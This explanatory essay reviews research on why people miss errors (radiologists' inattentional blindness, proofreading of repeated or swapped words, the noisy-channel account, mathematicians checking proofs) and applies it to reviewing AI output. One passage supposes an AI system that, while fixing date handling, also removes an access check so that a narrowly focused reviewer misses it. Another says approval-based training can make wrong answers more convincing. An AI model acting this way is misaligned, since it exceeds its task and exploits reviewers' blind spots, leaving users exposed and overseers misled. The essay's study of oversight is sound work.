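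Nobody in the second study reported a breast mass or swollen lymph nodes on the normal scan, so there is no sign that the list simply made them more likely to report these findings. Unlike the first group, the second group worked on their own computers and had only two scans to read, but a fall in misses from 66% to 3% is hard to explain without the change of instruction.

Radiologists noticed the medical findings more often than those in Drew's study noticed the gorilla, but two-thirds still missed a very large tumour. The objection about gorillas therefore changes the estimate of how often experts miss things more than the conclusion that they do.

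Some of these misses were probably search errors. The tumour lay outside the chest wall, where someone looking for lung nodules has little reason to look. The radiologists who missed it looked at it for an average of 0.5 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it. The times varied widely among those who missed it, so many of them probably barely looked at it, while a few looked for several seconds. More of the radiologists noticed the lymph nodes, which lay inside the chest wall.

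Evidence outside this experiment also suggests that instructions matter. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients known to have a particular kind of lesion. Specialists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Background information about a case doesn't always narrow what people find. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, Williams and others told radiologists that the patients in a set of abdominal scans were either liver donors or kidney donors, and asked them to report anything concerning. The radiologists searched the organ they had been told about more thoroughly, but they found abnormalities in the other organ about as often. Telling reviewers what material is for may be less risky than telling them to look for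 only one kind of error.

People also miss more when their main task is demanding. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which the researchers had left a swab at the edge of the picture. Among those who simply watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who had to count the movements of two instruments.

Tools that help with the main task can also make people miss other things. In another experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model in which the researchers had hidden a screw and a displaced optic nerve. Twelve of the 17 who used an ordinary display noticed at least one of the two, compared with only one of the 15 whose display outlined the anatomy over the picture. The second group did steer more accurately. In the swab experiment, an overlay made no difference. Its researchers suggest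 that participants in the earlier camera experiment missed more because they also had to manage the equipment.

### Whether expertise helps

Drew's gorilla study is only weak evidence that expertise offers some protection. Four radiologists noticed the gorilla and no untrained person did. If expertise made no difference and four of the 49 participants happened to notice it, all four would be radiologists about 5% of the time.

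Experience made no apparent difference to whether radiologists in the breast cancer experiment reported the tumour. Those who reported it averaged 12.8 years of experience, and those who missed it averaged 12.1. Chest specialists did no better than other radiologists, and radiologists who found more of the lung nodules were no more likely to notice the tumour.

In other fields, experts sometimes notice more than novices and sometimes less. Hults and colleagues report that 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on a car's dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But when medical students and qualified anaesthetists watched a video of a simulated operation, 83% of the students noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of the anaesthetists. The largest study they review, an online survey with 699 participants, found little difference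 between anaesthetists and trainees, and only 4.9% of participants reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray.

Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, tested when expertise might hurt performance. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. In the last pair, half of each group saw a small gorilla near the edge of one print. The other half saw a gorilla that covered nearly the whole print, blended in to look like thickened ridges.

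| | Analysts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Small gorilla near the edge | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large gorilla made of thickened ridges | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The analysts got 93% of their answers right on the matching task, compared with 69% for the novices, and spent about twice as long on the last pair. Robson and Tangen think the analysts missed the large gorilla because their training had taught them to ignore the thickness of ridges, which varies with how hard a finger presses. The difference between the groups in noticing the gorilla is statistically significant only if the count includes people who mentioned it in answer to follow-up questions, as well as those who mentioned it while comparing the prints.

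These results suggest that experts notice more of what they were trained to look for and less of what they were trained to ignore. An experienced programmer who has learned to skip routine code, such as the lines that load standard libraries, could then be worse than a beginner at noticing an error there. This claim about programmers is inferred from the fingerprint result, which comes from 20 people in each group.

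### How much people see without reporting it

Hults and colleagues question how many of the medical studies measured inattentional blindness. Their criteria require that the object be entirely unexpected, that the main task not require people to detect it, and that researchers measure directly whether people noticed it. Radiologists know that scans sometimes show unrelated diseases, so those in the breast cancer experiment may have kept some attention free for other findings. Because the scan contained two such findings, noticing one could also have led a radiologist to look for more.

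If so, the radiologists were dividing their attention between two tasks and doing the second one badly. This distinction could affect the choice of remedy. Tests of attention and memory can predict who divides their attention well, so an employer could use them to select staff. But a combined analysis of 38 articles found that these tests hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected. To help catch unexpected things, Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by someone with different expectations or a different task.

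The word "blindness" is also disputed. Researchers wait until after the event to ask people what they noticed, so some people may have seen the object and forgotten it. Nartker and colleagues (*eLife*, 2025) found that people who report seeing nothing retain some information about the object. Answering "no" when asked about the object is therefore poor evidence that a person took in nothing. It is still good evidence that they would not have reported the object, and a reviewer who doesn't report an error can't get it corrected.

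If people retain information they don't volunteer, specific questions might bring some of it out. In the experiment with the hidden screw, only four of the 32 participants said they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 reported the screw or the displaced nerve when the researchers asked about each one. Some of those answers may have been guesses. In the breast cancer experiment, two of the 17 radiologists who reported signs of breast cancer had just said they noticed no other medically relevant findings. To tell retained information from guesswork, researchers would need to ask the same questions of people whose material contained no such object.

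### Written reports and code

Most of this research uses images or video, but *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test with written documents. The researchers gave 90 physicians 12 minutes to read four radiology reports, describe any abnormalities and propose next steps. In one report, they had inserted an irrelevant sentence between two sentences about the patient's bones. For some physicians it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* that began "Don't blink". For the others it was a normal result from an eye examination.

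Of the physicians whose report contained the television quotation, 75% noticed it, but only 22% of the others noticed the eye examination. Senior physicians did not do significantly better than trainees. The eye examination used ordinary medical language and described a normal result, so it resembled the sentences that a physician looking for abnormalities would pass over. This is consistent with the experiments on grey shapes, in which people were less likely to notice things that resembled what they were ignoring.

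Kates and colleagues did not track the physicians' eyes, so they could not tell who had skipped the sentence and who had read it without noticing that it was out of place. Some physicians may have noticed the sentence but not thought it worth mentioning, especially the one about the harmless eye examination. The physicians also had some reason to be alert for odd statements because their task was to describe abnormalities, so the study is an imperfect test of inattentional blindness by the criteria of Hults and colleagues.

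Another study that Hults and colleagues review did use eye tracking, with 40 nursing students monitoring a simulated patient whose vital signs showed that he or she was going into shock from loss of blood and fluid. Twenty-six of the students looked at the relevant part of the simulation for at least 200 milliseconds and still failed to respond. They may not have noticed the change, or may have noticed it without understanding what it meant.

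None of the studies described here tested inattentional blindness in people reviewing code. If the medical results carry over, a narrow request could cause a reviewer to miss a serious error elsewhere in the same file. Suppose an AI system fixes how a program handles dates and, in the same file, removes a check that stops users from opening each other's records. A reviewer told only to confirm that the dates are right has much the same task as a radiologist marking nodules. They could read the function that opens the records, see that it handles dates correctly, and approve it without noticing that the check is gone.

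Reviewers may also miss an error even when they know what kind to look for. People search differently depending on how hard they expect the search to be, and Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) report in *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* that people can miss even a conspicuous target they expect if it appears in an unexpected setting. A reviewer looking for subtle mistakes in a complicated function might similarly overlook an obvious one in a simple function, though none of the studies described here tested this on code.

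## Why errors in fluent text escape proofreaders

Skilled readers look directly at most of the words on a page, so proofreaders should make few search errors. They still miss many errors, even when they know which kinds to look for. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) told students that a 14-page biography of Al Gore contained misspellings, repeated words and missing words, and asked them to mark each one. The 71 students included in the analysis caught 83% of the misspellings but only 48% of the repeated words and 52% of the missing ones.

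Unlike someone reading an X-ray, a reader of text can usually use the words before an error to predict what should come next. The reader can therefore take in the sentence the writer meant instead of the one on the page. Smooth, predictable prose makes this easier, and AI systems write smooth prose.

### How skilled readers move through text

In 1967, Kenneth Goodman called reading a "psycholinguistic guessing game". He thought skilled readers sampled a few cues from the page and guessed the rest, which would explain why people overlook misprints. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) conclude from later eye-tracking research that he was mostly wrong. Readers fixate most words, spend longer on rare words than on common ones, and tend to slow down or look back almost as soon as a word doesn't fit. They skip some words, especially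 predictable ones, but only after processing them fairly well from just outside the fovea. If an experimenter replaces the predictable word with a different one, readers are unlikely to skip it.

People who read systematically should notice an extra word. Huang and Staub describe a 2019 experiment in which Staub and two colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read 36 test sentences mixed with 72 others. After each test sentence, the researchers asked whether anything was wrong with it. After the others, they asked about the meaning, so that participants would read normally and not just hunt for errors.

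| Error | Example | How often readers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% |
| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 67% |
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | about 90% |

Skipping words explains only some of the missed errors. Readers who looked directly at both copies of a repeated "the" still missed the repetition 34% of the time.

The word "the" seems to be a special case. In another experiment that Huang and Staub review, people read aloud sentences containing either "the the" or "one one" in the same position. They left out one copy more than 30% of the time for "the" but less than 5% of the time for "one", although both words have three letters.

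### Missed errors that leave no trace in the gaze

When readers noticed a repeated "the", they spent longer on both copies than on a single "the" in a correct sentence. When they missed it, Huang and Staub found no difference from normal reading in how long they looked at each copy or how often they looked back. The same was true when two words were in the wrong order. Missing words may be an exception, because readers spent longer on the noun after a missing "the" whether or not they reported an error. But the word before the noun was also different in that version of the sentence, which could explain the delay.

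Radiologists often look for a long time at a tumour they miss, but readers who miss a repeated "the" look at it no longer than at any other "the". In the three-way scheme, most such misses would be recognition errors. Software that sent proofreaders back to the places they had looked at longest would not lead them to these errors. Readers may still respond to the repeated word in a way that eye tracking can't detect, and Huang and Staub suggest looking for such a response in recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

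Inattention accounts for some missed errors. Readers usually look longer at rare words than at common ones. In a study by Schad and colleagues, this difference shrank when readers were about to miss an error, which is a sign of a wandering mind. But those errors were blatant, such as words moved to a distant part of the sentence.

Careless reading is a weaker explanation for missing subtler errors. Slower readers were somewhat better at catching swapped words, with a correlation of 0.34, but individual readers did not speed up on the sentences where they missed an error. Huang and Staub also describe a small study of 17 children aged seven and eight, who read slowly and often looked at both copies of a repeated "the". The children reported an error in 18% of those sentences, about as often as in correct ones, so looking slowly at every word evidently isn't enough to catch this kind of error.

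### Swapped words and the sentence the reader expects

Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018), in *You That Read Wrong Again!*, showed that readers are more likely to miss a grammatical error when swapping two words would correct it. They asked people to decide, as quickly and accurately as possible, whether five-word sequences in French were grammatical. An English equivalent of their test sequences is "The white was cat big", which becomes correct if "was" and "cat" change places. The matching control is "The white was cat slowly", which no swap of two words can correct. Both conditions used the same words across the experiment, and each control became ungrammatical at the same point as its test sequence.

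The researchers tested 57 people in a laboratory and 94 online. According to Huang and Staub, participants wrongly accepted 12–16% of the sequences that swapping two words would correct, compared with about 3% of the controls. Pressure to answer quickly might have caused some of these errors, but it can't explain all of them. Huang and Staub's own *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading* (2021) reports two experiments with more natural reading, in which people missed about 14% of the swaps.

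### The noisy-channel account

One explanation compares reading to receiving a message over a noisy channel, such as a bad telephone line. Writers make slips and readers misperceive words, so it makes sense for a reader to work out what the writer probably meant. Edward Gibson and colleagues expressed this idea in 2013 with a rule from probability theory:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

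P(intended) is how likely a writer is to mean a particular sentence, before the reader has seen the page. P(seen | intended) is how likely a slip by the writer or the reader is to turn that sentence into the one the reader sees. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all candidate sentences turns it into a probability.

One of the test sentences used by Gibson and colleagues is "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Read literally, it means that the candle receives the daughter, but the writer may have meant that the daughter receives the candle and left out a "to". If 9,999 out of 10,000 writers of such a sentence mean something sensible, and a "to" goes missing once in 500 sentences, the sensible meaning has a relative weight of 0.9999 × 0.002, or about 0.002. The literal meaning requires no slip, so its weight is about 0.0001 × 1,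 or 0.0001. The sensible meaning is therefore 20 times as likely, which gives it a probability of about 95%.

The table repeats the calculation for two other cases, again with invented figures.

| What the reader sees | Writers who mean something sensible | Chance of the slip | Probability of the sensible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gave the candle the daughter" | 99.99% | "to" dropped: 1 in 500 | 95% |
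| "gave the daughter to the candle" | 99.99% | "to" added: 1 in 50,000 | 17% |
| "gave the candle the daughter", among many odd sentences | 98% | "to" dropped: 1 in 500 | 9% |

Gibson and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Their participants often supplied a missing "to" but seldom ignored an extra one. They also made fewer corrections when the experiment contained many implausible sentences.

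The account can also explain why readers miss a repeated "the" far more often than a repeated noun. A reader may process a short, common word just before looking at it and again while looking at it. Staub and colleagues suggest that readers mistake the second "the" for a second look at the first.

A missing "not" could be much more dangerous than a missing "the". Suppose a manual omits the "not" from "operators must not bypass an alarm". An experienced engineer who knows the rule might supply the word without noticing, but a new operator might follow the instruction as written. Similarly, a programmer who knows what a loop should do might see the condition they expect and miss an error in the one the computer will run. These examples go beyond the sentences that researchers have tested.

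The evidence for the account has two main weaknesses. One is that Gibson and colleagues asked, after the sentence about the candle, whether the daughter had received something, and a person who answered "yes" may have noticed the error and guessed what the writer meant. Huang and Staub point to other experiments in which readers seem to make such inferences without a prompt.

The version by Gibson and colleagues has a harder problem. In it, readers first perceive the faulty sentence and then correct it, so their eyes should react to the fault before the correction, but they usually don't.

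Huang and Staub suggest that readers recognise words one at a time but sometimes wait before fitting them into the sentence. In "The boy on sat the school bus", a reader might recognise "on" and "sat" before working out how either fits. The reader could then settle on the sensible order without any disruption to their eye movements. Huang and Staub have not yet built a working model of this idea, which would let them test its predictions in detail.

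### Whether readers process several words at once

Mirault and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which readers identify several neighbouring words at once and keep only an approximate record of each word's position. In their model, readers quickly form an outline of the sentence's grammar and place each word where it fits. A reader could recognise "cat" before "was" and put it in the earlier position, and so never perceive the wrong order.

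Huang and Staub raise several objections to the idea that readers identify neighbouring words together. If they did, a rare word should lengthen the fixation on the word before it, but most carefully controlled experiments have found no such delay. Supporters reply that readers can keep track of which information belongs to which position. In other experiments, people briefly saw two words at once and had to judge both. Their scores fitted a model in which they could process only one of the two.

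The model was also designed to explain swaps. It doesn't explain why people miss a repeated "the" so much more often than a repeated noun, or why they don't notice when a word is missing.

Huang and Staub also report preliminary results from an experiment that displayed sentences one word at a time. Participants could not have identified neighbouring words together, yet they still missed about 20% of the swaps. Processing words together might add to the problem in ordinary reading, but misses seem to occur without it. Software that showed reviewers one word at a time would therefore probably not prevent them.

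### What changes when people proofread

People read differently when they are looking for errors, and how they read depends on the errors they expect. In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tracked the eyes of 48 people who first read sentences for meaning and then proofread other sentences for spelling errors that produced non-words, such as "trcak" for "track". Another 48 people did the same tasks, but the errors they had to find were real words in the wrong place, such as "trial" for "trail".

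To learn how proofreading changed reading, the researchers measured how long participants looked at words in error-free sentences. Some sentences contained either a common word, such as "metal", or a rarer one, such as "alloy". In others, the word was easy or hard to predict, as when a gardener pulls up "weeds" or "roses". The table shows how much longer participants looked at the rarer or less predictable word, including time spent rereading it.

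| Errors to find | Rarer words: reading | Rarer words: proofreading | Less predictable words: reading | Less predictable words: proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-words ("trcak") | 16 ms | 51 ms | 22 ms | 17 ms |
| Wrong words ("trial") | 8 ms | 63 ms | 21 ms | 75 ms |

Both groups slowed down more for rare words when proofreading than when reading normally. Only the group looking for wrong words also slowed down more for words that were hard to predict. A proofreader can reject "trcak" without considering the rest of the sentence, but has to understand the sentence to reject "trial".

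The larger effect of predictability was statistically reliable only when the measurement included rereading. Schotter and colleagues suggest that people waited to see how the sentence continued before judging the word. For instance, a sentence about runners who "trained on the trial" could continue with "course".

Wrong words were also harder to catch. Participants looking for them found 81%, although they slowed down more than participants looking for non-words, who found 89%. Reading speed fell from 304 to 226 words per minute in the wrong-word group and from 327 to 299 in the non-word group.

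These catch rates are probably higher than those in ordinary proofreading. Participants saw one short sentence at a time, a third of the sentences contained an error, and each wrong answer brought up the message "INCORRECT!" for three seconds. A reviewer of a long report gets no such feedback and usually doesn't know how many errors to expect.

A real word used wrongly, such as "trial", is a better model for errors in AI prose than a non-word such as "trcak", which a spellchecker can catch. A reviewer who skims for typos would be reading at the faster pace that suits finding non-words. Even a reviewer who looks for wrong words will tend to spend less time on those that fit the sentence well, so a wrong word that seems to belong may get less scrutiny than an unusual but correct one.

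### Errors in predictable words

Harris and Perfetti tested whether people miss more errors in predictable words. They placed the same misspelling in two versions of a sentence, such as "sistem" after either "solar" or "cosmos". They counted a word as predictable if at least five out of ten people could guess it from the rest of the sentence, and as unpredictable if no more than one could. Each misspelling sounded like the correct word.

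The students caught about 86% of the misspellings in unpredictable words and 80% of those in predictable ones. They did worst, at 77%, when the error was in an unstressed syllable of a predictable word. Harris and Perfetti think readers identify a predictable word sooner and examine it less carefully.

In two further experiments, the researchers gave new groups of students the same text with different instructions. They told one group to concentrate on finding errors rather than understanding the text, and that group caught 84% of the misspellings. They asked the other group to read for meaning and circle any errors they happened to notice. Those who circled any caught an average of 71% of the misspellings and about a third of the repeated and missing words. Both groups again caught more misspellings in unpredictable words, although the evidence was weaker when the researchers tested whether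 the effect held across different words as well as different people.

How common a word is may also matter. Schotter and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to notice a misspelling of a rare word, such as "sleat" for "sleet", than of a common one, such as "grean" for "green". Evidence on such questions is limited. Cambridge Assessment's literature review *What impacts success in proofreading?* found so few experiments on proofreading itself that it also drew on research into how easy text is to read.

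### Whether knowing the text helps

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people miss more errors in a text they have read before, when they can predict more of its words. Levy's *Proofreading familiar text* (1983) found that, within a limited time, people caught more spelling errors in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. A 1984 follow-up by Levy and Begin, with the same title, removed a possible flaw in the original design and found that people proofread familiar passages both faster and more accurately. The researchers concluded that familiarity made people more efficient, and that they still analysed both the look and the meaning of the words.

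Harris and Perfetti report that Pilotti and Chodorow found the opposite in 2012, with participants catching fewer errors when the text was more familiar. Pilotti and Chodorow thought the materials might explain the difference. Levy's participants proofread whole essays, while theirs read whole essays first and then proofread sentences taken from them.

How a person came to know a text may also affect how well they proofread it. In earlier work by Pilotti and colleagues, people were better at noticing misspellings in a passage if they had typed it out. Writing their own essay using its information gave no such advantage. Typing makes a person attend to the exact words, while writing an essay depends mainly on the ideas.

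A person who asks an AI system for a report, and perhaps supplies an outline, knows the ideas before reading it. If these results apply to AI output, that knowledge won't help them notice errors in the wording. The noisy-channel account suggests it could even make those errors harder to notice, because the person has a strong expectation of what each passage should mean. The experiments on familiarity mainly tested spelling, so they don't settle whether such a person would catch errors of fact.

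### False statements that fit the sentence

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The question has no spelling or grammar errors, and Moses is also a biblical figure, so the name fits well enough that people answer the question they expected. The noisy-channel account could explain this the same way it explains a missing "to", since the question about Noah is much more likely and saying "Moses" is an easy slip.

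Words that make no sense in their context don't seem to affect readers' eye movements any more reliably than a repeated "the" does. Huang and Staub cite a 2008 study by Bohan and Sanford in which such words disrupted eye movements only when readers consciously noticed the problem.

People who fall for the Moses illusion already know the fact they need to spot the error, but a reviewer often doesn't. Suppose an AI system writes that a clinical trial enrolled 412 patients when the correct number was 214. The sentence reads equally well with either number, and nothing the reviewer knows makes one more likely than the other. Reading more slowly can't reveal the error, so the reviewer has to check the source or another passage that gives the right number.

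### Whether AI prose is more predictable

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared 496 news articles by journalists with rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model. They told the model to keep all the facts but use its own words. They measured how predictable each word was using surprisal, which is −log P(word | preceding words). A word certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and the less likely a word is, the higher its surprisal.

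| | Human articles | AI rewrites | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal per word | – | – | −6.5% |
| Word length | 4.95 letters | 5.25 letters | +6.1% |
| How common the words are | – | – | −7.6% |
| Words per article | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted reading time per article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The rewrites were more predictable in context, which would normally make them quicker to read, but they also used longer and less common words, which slow readers down. Overall, the predicted reading time per word went up slightly.

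The reading times in this study are estimates from a program, and no one read the articles themselves. Cekini and colleagues had trained the program on recordings of people reading newspaper articles, a detective novel and short encyclopedia-style texts. When they tested it on other texts, its estimates were wrong by about 15 milliseconds per word on average, while the difference between human and AI prose was only 3.5 milliseconds. Averaging over 496 pairs would cancel out random errors, but not a consistent error in the estimates for AI prose. The researchers caution that their tests don't establish how accurate the program is for such small differences.

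The surprisal figure also came from a language model, but not the one that wrote the rewrites. One model's prose may be more predictable to another model than to people.

Fluent AI text plausibly hides errors, but this is an inference from two separate results. Harris and Perfetti found that people miss more misspellings in predictable words, and Cekini and colleagues found that AI rewrites are more predictable. The effect of predictability alone could be small. A word that half of people can guess has about 70% less surprisal than one that a tenth can guess, and a difference at least that large changed the share of misspellings caught by only about six percentage points. The AI rewrites lowered surprisal by only 6.5% on average, which should matter much less. Their rarer words might even help reviewers, since people notice misspellings more easily in rare words.

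A stronger reason for concern is that AI systems can state false things in otherwise correct sentences, as in the clinical trial example. Training a model on human approval can also make its wrong answers more convincing, because people may reward answers that sound right.

A direct test would insert the same false statements into human articles and AI rewrites, then compare how many reviewers caught in each without knowing who wrote which. Eye tracking could then show whether reviewers skipped the false statements in the AI versions or read them without noticing the errors.

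## Errors that show only when separate parts are compared

Many serious errors are mismatches between parts that each look correct on their own. A wrong enrolment figure in a report looks fine until the reviewer finds the right figure elsewhere. Similarly, a line of a proof may not follow from the line before it, a function may not do what its specification requires, and a report's conclusion may go beyond its data.

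Retraction Watch's *Journal tags ‘impossible’ case report with short erratum* (2026) describes a medical journal's report about a woman whose aorta, the body's main artery, ruptured three days after she gave birth. According to the report, she gave written consent to publication but died less than two hours after reaching the emergency room. Case reports routinely include a statement of consent, and the time of death is not unusual in itself. A reader noticed the contradiction and wrote to the editor about four months after publication.

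The three-way sorting of misses works badly for these errors because it depends on each error having a single location. Suppose researchers drew a box around the consent statement and tracked a reviewer who read the whole report but missed the contradiction. They would record a recognition error or a decision error, depending on how long the reviewer looked at the box. Neither label describes the real failure, which was not comparing the two statements. Eye movements between the statements are better evidence of a comparison, although a reader can also compare a statement with one they remember, without looking back.

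### How mathematicians and students check proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eyes of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged six short proofs valid or invalid. Participants took as long as they liked over each proof. The first four were students' attempts to prove the same theorem. The researchers presented the other two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

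| Proof | Clear mistake | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Disputed | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Disputed | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Disputed | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Yes | 0 | 8 |

Every mathematician rejected all three proofs that contained a clear mistake. The students accepted those proofs in 28 of 54 judgements, which is no better than chance. The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so the students had not simply rushed.

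Students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulas across the six proofs, so these figures imply that the mathematicians spent about seven minutes on the words and the students about five. Words such as "then", "so" and "suppose" express most of the logic of a proof, so Inglis and Alcock concluded that the students had paid less attention to how the statements fitted together. The students may also have found the formulas harder to take in, since their average fixation on a formula lasted 433 milliseconds, compared with 343 for the mathematicians.

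Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, averaging 78.8 saccades from one line to another per proof, compared with 53.3 for students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the reasons that justify going from one line to the next. Proofs leave out many warrants to save space, so the reader has to notice that a step needs one, work out what it is and decide whether it holds.

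To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often each reader of Proof 6 looked at a line, went back to the line before it and returned. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these round trips at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, and students made 5.0 more. However, six steps needed a warrant and only two did not. If the figures are totals, a reader who went back and forth more at every step would also show a larger difference, which weakens the result's support for the explanation.

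The students and mathematicians in the study differed in far more than their eye movements, so a student who copied the mathematicians' back-and-forth reading might still not know which reason to look for. Inglis and Alcock suggested training students to explain each step to themselves, which would address how they reason as well as how they read.

### Two comparisons in a flawed proof

Proof 4 is short enough to check in full. The theorem is that for any positive integer n, if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Apart from small changes of wording, the proof runs as follows:

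1. Let n be a positive integer such that n² is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m, where m is a positive integer.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. That equals 3m times 3m, so m must be a multiple of 3.

Comparing line 2 with line 1 reveals the first fault. In line 1, only n² is a multiple of 3. In line 2, n itself is a multiple of 3, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. The step needs a reason because it fails for some other numbers. For example, 2² is a multiple of 4, but 2 is not. The step works for 3 because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of its factors, but the proof omits this reason.

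A reader can find the second fault by comparing line 4 with the theorem. The proof should end with a conclusion about n, but it ends with one about m. That conclusion is also false, since m is 1 when n is 3.

Line 3 contains most of the algebra, and all of it is correct. A student who concentrated on the formulas could have checked them carefully and become more confident in the proof. Eye-tracking software would show good coverage and long dwell times for that student.

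A reader might excuse the first fault in Proof 4, the jump from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n", by filling in the missing fact about primes. Five of the 12 mathematicians may have done this when they accepted Proof 3, which makes the same jump. Even with that fact filled in, the last line of Proof 4 would still be wrong.

Readers can find some errors in a proof without comparing lines. One line of Proof 6 states that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is divisible by a prime that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. A reader can find this mistake by testing a few numbers.

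### When experts disagree about what is an error

The mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the three disputed proofs. Some of their objections were about style. One rejected Proof 2 because its author had most of the ingredients but had not put them in order or explained them. Other objections were mathematical. Proof 5 derives the integral of 1/x, and one mathematician could not tell how its author defined the exponential function and the logarithm. Another thought the proof was "probably valid" but had many hidden assumptions.

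Some mathematicians may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation should have brought them to agreement. Or they may have had different standards for how much an author can leave to the reader. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one proof from undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, which fits the second explanation. The mathematicians who rejected it were also more confident than those who accepted it. They may have found a definite fault, but their confidence isn't enough to show that they were right.

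The disagreement may not extend to most proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. They strongly agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid.

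Researchers can't count hits and misses without knowing which items are faulty, which is why Inglis and Alcock did not report how many answers were correct in their 2012 study. People who grade AI-written proofs face the same difficulty. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where paid experts graded AI systems' answers to mathematics problems. The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, but some answers fell close to that "murky threshold". Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same proof without either missing anything.

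### Whether mathematicians skim a proof first

Radiologists and programmers often begin with an overview, and many mathematicians believe they do too. In 2008, the education researcher Keith Weber interviewed eight mathematicians, several of whom described reading a proof for its structure before going back for the details. In a later survey by Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

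In their 2012 recordings, Inglis and Alcock found no sign that mathematicians scan a proof before reading it closely. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and students 66% of the way through. One mathematician told the researchers afterwards that she usually scanned a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she had not.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied that averages hide differences between readings. From individual readings, they concluded that half of the mathematicians had read through Proof 5 within the first 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming* (2013), objected that a single early fixation on the last line may mean nothing, since a blink or a head movement can produce one. One mathematician's gaze landed on the last line of Proof 5 after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return there until 51%, after the person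 had read more or less in order. Inglis and Alcock examined the recordings of all 12 mathematicians and estimated that the fastest first reading took around 30% of the total time, which they thought it would be strange to call skimming.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a scan. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues used the word for a programmer's first reading, which took up roughly the first 30% of the review time. A mathematician who takes 30% of the time to read a proof once may be doing something similar, but most of the mathematicians were slower than that.

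Both sides accepted that the proofs were much shorter than those in research papers. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore asked ten mathematicians to choose a research paper that they planned to read but had not yet started. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the mathematicians spent 17 to 65 minutes reading them. The researchers plotted each person's position in the paper over time, smoothing the curve so that stray fixations would not count. They defined skimming as reaching the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time, and none of the ten did this. Five read roughly from beginning to end, and three read in order but went back over certain sections. The researchers also found no skimming when they looked at how each person read the first self-contained argument in their paper.

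If each mathematician had a 92% chance of skimming, the probability of finding no skimmers among ten would be about one in 100 billion. That figure overstates the conflict with the survey, because someone can truthfully say that skimming is "not uncommon" for them and still skim only some of the papers they read. But even if the chance were only 50%, the result would have a probability of about one in 500 by the test that Inglis and Alcock used.

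The set-up may have discouraged skimming. Participants had to move through the pages one at a time with the cursor keys, so they could not jump to the end. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that mathematicians may use "skimming" to mean something much slower, and that the whole session may have been a skim before a closer reading on another day.

The participants were also reading to understand the papers, as if they had to write a short summary for a review database. They might have read differently as referees. However, in a later experiment, experts and novices each read one proof to understand it and another to judge its validity, and their eye movements differed very little between the two tasks. In proofreading, by contrast, people slowed down when they were looking for errors. Perhaps understanding a proof already requires working out why each line follows, so a separate check adds less.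 The proofs in that experiment were short, so the finding may not apply to refereeing a long paper.

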